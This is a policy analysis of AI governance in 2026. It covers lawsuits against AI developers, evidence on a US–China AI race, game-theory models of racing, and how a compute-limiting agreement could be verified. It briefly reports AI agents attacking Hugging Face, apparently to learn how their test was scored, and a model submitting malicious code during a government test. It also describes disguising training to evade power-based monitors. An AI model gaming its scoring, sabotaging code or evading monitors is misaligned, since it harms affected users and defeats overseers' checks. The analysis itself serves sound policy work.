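Limits on political spending would be the hardest remedy to adopt. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies have a constitutional right to spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they act independently of candidates. Congress could require faster and fuller disclosure of donors, but a cap on independent spending would need a new ruling or a constitutional amendment.

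Lawsuits let people outside the partnership act without its permission. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Private plaintiffs suing under the state's unfair competition law must normally show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe.

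California's case against OpenAI, filed four days later, is narrower and probably stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state calls the July attack on Hugging Face foreseeable and blames it on inadequate safeguards. The attack has already happened, so the court won't have to predict the future of AI. The case also shows the value of state governments that can act when federal officials prefer to cooperate with a company.

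### The case for staying close

Supporters of partnership reply that a government that keeps its distance from AI firms will know little about AI and depend on others to explain it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early access to models could help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible abuses before release. A ministry without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it, and buying from several suppliers would require it to work with more companies.

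The dispute in June partly supports this reply. Officials learned about the bypass from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models. With better testers of its own, the government would have depended less on one company's report about another. But Anthropic and the government had tested Fable's safeguards together in the weeks before its launch, which did not prevent the confrontation.

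The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since both would replace secret discretion with a statute. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and wants the same rules for all frontier developers. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. They could still disagree about how much companies should help to design the tests, and whether a court should have to approve an order before it takes effect. Such a law would remove the administration's discretion, and in early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to publish its framework.

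## Are states racing, and does racing make AI less safe?

American officials and AI companies often defend light regulation and close partnership by pointing to a race with China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the usual argument, which is that the United States should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Thompson often heard this from people who first admitted they were not experts on China.

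Whether the two countries are racing is a separate question from whether racing makes AI less safe. A company might skip safety tests to beat a competitor in the same city even if neither government cared about superintelligence.

### China's plans and spending

China's "AI Plus" initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The country's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, goes slightly further, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It interprets "explore" as a sign that Beijing doubts that scaling up today's models is the only route to AGI, or doesn't want to base national strategy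 on a disputed concept. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something more like electricity than a superhuman mind. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Officials with that goal have little reason to want a machine nobody can control.

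Chinese companies also spend much less. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. But the gap is weak evidence about China's goals, because export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so they would spend much less even if China wanted to race.

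How China uses the chips it has is more informative. Osaji (2026) points out in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the Five-Year Plan centralises control over where companies build data centres. But Transformer found no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Osaji also notes that China favours cheap models that anyone can download. If the government expected one model to let it dominate the world, it would be unlikely to let companies give their models away.

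Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. The evidence supports these conclusions, but all of it is public, and public documents such as a Five-Year Plan would not reveal a secret programme.

### America's mixed signals

American policy looks more like a race. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his 2025 AI Action Plan aims for global dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Joe Biden's officials came to combine helping American companies pursue AGI with slowing China down. Officials who restrict a rival's chips because they fear its progress are acting as they would in an arms race.

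But Trump's officials have disagreed about what counts as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. That goal is a reason to sell chips to China, and the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. It would be strange for the administration to sell its main rival chips that could help it build superintelligence if it thought the first country to do so would rule the world.

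American companies are pursuing superintelligence more openly than the US or Chinese government. They often say they can't stop because of China, but Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks the strongest pressure on them comes from one another.

### Who promotes the race story

In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues traced how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. The Transformer article, by one of the paper's co-authors, gives many examples:

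- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Scale had received a $249 million deal from the Pentagon in 2022.
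- OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests such as faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

These examples show that companies benefit from the story, but the threat could still be real. Commercial motives also don't explain everything. Some of the people who shaped Biden's chip controls came from research groups worried about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded several of those groups, is also Transformer's main funder.

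Talk of an AI race may still help create one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Signs that this is changing

Evidence that China wants more advanced AI grew during 2026. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Some estimates cited in Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) put China's best models three to six months behind America's, so Beijing could join a race quickly if it changed its mind.

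In mid-November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. This suggests that people close to the leadership now take the possibility seriously. Their concern could make them more cautious or more eager to build such AI first. The article did not call for a slowdown.

The controls that Rendall and colleagues found missing have also begun to appear. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving to make its companies keep their most capable models closed. Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. American Action Forum describes US export controls that spread from chips to cloud computing and, in 2026, to AI models. Rhodium Group expects each country's measures to provoke stronger ones from the other, and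 warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

Both governments can explain these measures as protection against cyberattacks. A security dilemma starts this way, even if neither government wants superintelligence.

### Three dangers for a country that races

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country, because a race risks defeat, war and loss of control.

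An American sprint could make defeat more likely by persuading China to start one of its own.

The race may also cause a war, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and each side might believe it would win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

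Racing leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, takes researchers away from it and discourages American and Chinese scientists from working together. It also lets the least cautious developer decide how much risk everyone takes. Because one country's loss of control over its AI would harm every country, Rendall and colleagues want governments to share solutions to the alignment problem. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

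### When does racing pay?

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Superintelligence is worth 100 in total, and a catastrophe leaves both countries with 0. If both hold back, they split the value equally and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, so each can expect 50 × 0.95, or 47.5. If both race, the split is the same but the risk rises to 60 percent, so each can expect 50 × 0.4, or 20. If only one races, it gets 90 percent of the value, the other gets 10 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is *p*.

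| What happens | Expected value for the United States if *p* is 30% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Only the United States races | 63 | 45 |
| Only China races | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 20 | 20 |

At 30 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 63 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 20 by racing and 7 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 20 each, though each would get 47.5 if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but rejects it, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

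At a risk of 50 percent, racing alone has a payoff of 45, less than the 47.5 from mutual restraint, so neither country gains by breaking that restraint. This is true once the risk exceeds about 47 percent, where 90 × (1 − *p*) equals 47.5. But mutual racing is also stable at a risk of 50 percent, because stopping alone reduces a country's payoff from 20 to 5. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. At that risk, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 86 percent sure that China will.

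Evidence about risk can therefore make restraint possible, but both countries have to believe it. Suppose American leaders put *p* at 50 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 30 percent. China will race whatever the United States does, and if the Americans realise this, they will race as well. Even an alarming American study would change nothing if it were kept secret. A test that scientists from both countries ran together might persuade both governments, and each would know that the other had seen the result. The governments would still need a way to detect cheating.

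The example treats catastrophe as only slightly worse than defeat. If leaders value catastrophe at −100, holding back is better than racing at 30 percent risk, whatever the rival does. The expected payoff is 42.5 for holding back and 33 for racing if the rival holds back, and −23 and −40 if the rival races. Whether leaders think extinction is much worse than losing to a rival may therefore matter as much as their estimate of the risk.

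*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds similar results in a more realistic model. Two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low and slow down to the pace of safety research when it is high. In between, they could do either. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

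In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks and examines what happens when each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In the paper, firms that trust each other too little race until disaster strikes. Getting news about a rival faster doesn't always help, because each firm then also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

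### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model of an AI race. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

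A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own or everyone's. For a maximum capability of 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

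| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more hostility and more teams both raise the risk, as expected. Surprisingly, information also raises it. In a race between two teams, a team that knows nothing about its own ability chooses complete safety, because it can't tell whether cutting corners will win the race or just make its own victory more dangerous.

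A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. The winner is then dangerous only if every other team is weak as well, which is fairly unlikely. When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. If two hostile teams know that they are exactly equal, each has a reason to be slightly less careful than the other, until neither takes any precautions. Two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so the risk is higher. (The order can reverse when both hostility and the maximum capability are low.)

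This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead allows more safety. When *e* is 1 and everyone knows the scores, a leader that is ahead by 1 can choose complete safety and still win, while a leader that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.5. But the lead has to be large, and the rival has to know about it. A lead of a few months, such as the one OpenAI had over DeepSeek, may be the most dangerous kind.

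### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead and on how "decisive" the race is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 95 percent of the time when it is 6.

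States take fewer risks when luck matters more, because cutting corners no longer makes victory much more likely. As a result, open information is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races, with decisiveness above about 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate. In less decisive races, openness is safer because states compete less hard when they discover a large gap between them.

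Secrecy led the United States to overestimate the Soviet missile programme in the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. If American companies are exaggerating China's interest in superintelligence, they could lead the United States to repeat this mistake.

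Emery-Xu and colleagues use a few historical cases to illustrate the model, so they can't test it. Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be. If a small lead in self-improving AI grows rapidly, the race is very decisive and publishing each side's capabilities could be harmful. If knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson believe, openness is probably safer. Even in a decisive race, the payoff example gives a reason to share evidence about danger, as distinct from information about who is ahead.

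Leads look less reassuring in other models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that, in the same line of research, a larger gap increases the danger when hostility is high.

### What people did in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people. They paired the players, and in each round a player could take a safe step forward or an unsafe one that was 50 percent longer and paid more. Unsafe steps increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

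The two main predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and in one analysis their odds of choosing it were nearly double. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the difference was statistically significant in only some analyses.

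This modestly supports the idea that competitors copy each other's recklessness. But every player was in a race, so the experiment can't show that people would have been safer without one. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a runaway AI would harm everyone.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence that competition erodes safety comes from companies' own explanations for changing their safety commitments. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and its executives referred to a global competition for AI leadership. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic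 gave up its commitment to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to keep such promises alone while competitors rushed ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tied how cautious they would be to what their rivals do, as the models predict, though a company might name its competitors to excuse a change it wanted anyway. Google's executives referred to competition only in general terms.

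The evidence on testing is a little weaker. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, down from months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, but automated tests can't be relied on to find problems that nobody has thought of, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

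Most of this pressure came from other American companies. In one clear case, Chinese competition affected OpenAI's schedule. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, though he did not say it would test them less.

Governments have used the race to justify weaker rules, but the race didn't necessarily cause them. Sacks said DeepSeek's model proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some developers to share safety test results with the government. But Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released the model, so the model can't have been the reason. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest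 models, regardless of how they were used.

Misconduct by AI agents is the hardest problem to trace to competition. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored their test. That suggests a mistake in training, which a company with no competitors could also make. In the same month, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell. Competition may have left both companies less time to fix such faults, but neither incident proves that it did.

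Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any model in the past year, according to Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing that Thorbecke cites. Racing could explain this, but so could weak demand from customers and regulators.

### What would settle the two questions

China's response to a real American slowdown would be the best test of its intentions. Until such a slowdown happens, outsiders can watch for steps that make sense mainly in a race to superintelligence: pooling the country's best chips in one state project, forbidding leading researchers to publish or travel, and keeping the strongest models from Chinese companies as well as foreigners. Closing models to foreigners alone would be weaker evidence, because fear of cyberattacks could explain it. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China altogether, that would suggest its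 leaders had started to believe their own statements about a race.

To find out whether competition makes AI less safe, researchers need to know how long each company tested each model, which problems testers found late, and when the company set the release date. If competition does reduce safety, testing should get shorter when a rival is about to release a model, and longer when a law makes every company run the same tests. Standardized incident reports would show whether companies that hurry have more accidents. The slowdown that several AI executives endorsed in September 2026 could provide a comparison, but only if the companies slow down and publish their testing records from before and after.

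## Can rivals verify an agreement, and how long would it hold?

Even if two countries would both gain from slowing down, each needs to know that the other has done so. Large-scale computing is much easier to check than progress in algorithms, because only a few factories can make advanced chips, large data centres use as much electricity as a town, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A better algorithm may be known only to a few researchers.

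### From declaration to monitoring

#### Declaration

A declaration gives inspectors something to compare with what they find. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could make one. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how many hours. It would then separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them.

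Companies could start doing this now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. But a company under pressure could mislabel its research or use chips that don't appear in its log. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, though they argue stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

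#### Chip counts

New chips are the easiest to count because their supply chain depends on so few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods and concludes that a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

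Chips that already exist are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites.

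Satellites can spot a large secret data centre more easily than a small one. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the estimates rely on public research. But the 2025 draft treaty covers any cluster with more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites reliably find. Enforcing that limit would depend mostly on sales records and informants.

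#### Inspection

Inspectors could start work immediately. They can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

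Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This is expensive because idle chips earn nothing, but cheating is difficult.

#### Technical monitoring

If the chips stay on, inspectors need to know how the chips are being used, because a chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within hours. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested one way to tell. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

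They also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested a detector on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It caught training at least 99 percent of the time under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent of the time under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at that disguise raised the figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so cheating would put a developer at a disadvantage even if it went undetected.

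These are good results, but they come from a single chip. At the same error rate, the software would misread about 300 chips at a site with 10,000 in each round of recordings, though repeated recordings might correct many of the errors. Researchers are also working on more specific checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a chip's electric current to check the work its owner has declared, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

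Meters inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide use. Cryptographic proof that a company trained a model as it claims also needs more research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Governments could set up the human methods fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

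#### What these checks would miss

None of the chip-based methods can detect a better algorithm. Inspectors would have to learn about it from someone who knows, so protecting whistleblowers matters as much as having good sensors.

Small training runs can also add up to a large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could work together on a banned run. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

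A thief who copies a finished model skips the training run that inspectors look for, and the copying doesn't change the number of chips at the victim's data centre. The best protection is to prevent the theft, and Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model from leaving its data centre, along with close monitoring of the site.

### When inspection weakens security

Inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also expose its secrets, making it less safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. If no level of inspection can reassure the rival without endangering the inspected country, both sides will keep arming even though they would prefer a deal.

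After the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even at places where it had no weapons to hide.

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might confirm that nobody was running a banned experiment, but also learn how the company trains its models and where the building is vulnerable to sabotage. Monitoring instruments create the same problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and even the text its users typed.

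AI companies may limit what outside evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Both organizations are American and Anthropic had invited METR in, so inspectors from a rival country would probably see much less.

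A country could reduce the problem by letting inspectors check a claim without seeing everything behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries vet and guard a small computing cluster, rerun a sample of the declared work there, and report only whether the results match. They list building such clusters as a remaining challenge.

### Nuclear and biological precedents

The treaties on strategic nuclear weapons are the best evidence that rivals can manage this tradeoff. The first, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which each country could count by satellite. It didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, partly because satellites couldn't see them, and both countries later added thousands.

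By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, they had agreed to much more intrusive checks. They exchanged lists of their weapons, shared data from missile tests and let inspectors visit each other's bases. An inspector could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Both countries met the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads by 2001. Inspections continued under its successor, New START, until the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

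The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, did far worse. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

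Countries later tried to add inspections to the ban. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Biology laboratories resemble AI research more closely than missile silos do, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, just as a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers or carry out a banned training run.

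Hatz lists other weaknesses that critics have pointed out in the nuclear analogy: AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and nobody knows how quickly the technology will develop. Chips are a bottleneck for AI, as enriched uranium is for bombs, but better algorithms let the same chips produce more capable AI every year.

An agreement also depends on political conditions. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study also argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, better sensors alone won't persuade China to accept an agreement that freezes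 an American lead.

### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would keep paying to verify a pause in AI development. The answer depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. In the main example, a country six months behind cheats while the leader stays paused, and the breach becomes decisive when the cheating country catches up.

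The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

However, chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating after 12 months therefore needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.74. The leader has less time to respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

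#### Why cooperation fails

In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. If its rival does catch it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1.0. If the probability of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which falls below the 2.5 from pausing once *p* exceeds about 32 percent.

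Inspectors must therefore have at least a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat within the response window. As the window shrinks, they have to search more intensively, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, the cost to each country is about 10.3 divided by the length of the window in months, so it rises from 0.86 at the start of the pause to 1.80 after 24 months.

A country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for the monitoring.

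| Assumptions | Shortest workable catch-up time | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never works |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
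| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | Never works |

Matched safety research makes a pause safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then willing to spend more on monitoring and has less to gain by cheating.

If monitoring costs half as much, the two countries can search twice as intensively, so a shorter window is enough. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a follower that started cheating any later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, but they have only 12 months on the first day.

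Cooperation is harder between rivals with equal computing power. The follower would catch up with the leader in 4.4 months, so cooperation could not begin without cheaper monitoring. This is a reason to doubt that a pause will become easier as China catches up with the United States.

#### How seriously to take the dates

These inputs are illustrative, and the dates are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the model's assumptions about how much countries value survival and control of AI. Other plausible inputs change the results a lot. With the much higher catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so the follower has no reason to fear getting caught.

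Although a 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating not worth the risk, a government that cheats anyway goes undetected 68 percent of the time. Leaders who fear permanent subordination would probably insist on a higher chance of detection.

The model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's problem that monitoring reveals secrets. It includes only the resources that monitoring uses. If revealing those secrets hurt each country as much as giving up those resources, the agreement would never start.

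The model's general result, that a given lead provides less time if research capacity grows during a pause, is more reliable than its dates. Plan A's planned five-year pause would therefore need monitoring that gets cheaper or faster as it goes on. Governments could also stop adding chips, since growth in computing power shortens that time in the model.

### When better algorithms replace chips

Freezing the number of chips would not stop algorithms from improving. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

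A day later, a user of the LessWrong forum called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Plan A would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters can also do so, that assumption may be wrong. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

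A rough calculation suggests that the worry is justified. By the 2025 draft's arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months at full speed, or in nine or ten months at 40 percent of full speed, which is more realistic. A site of that size is near the limit of what satellites can find, and a government might be able to hide it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then two years later about 1,100 chips could achieve the same ability in the same time, with cooling units that would look like a supermarket's.

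Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. The 2025 draft's limit of 10²⁴ would cover those models, but enforcing it would mean finding much smaller sites.

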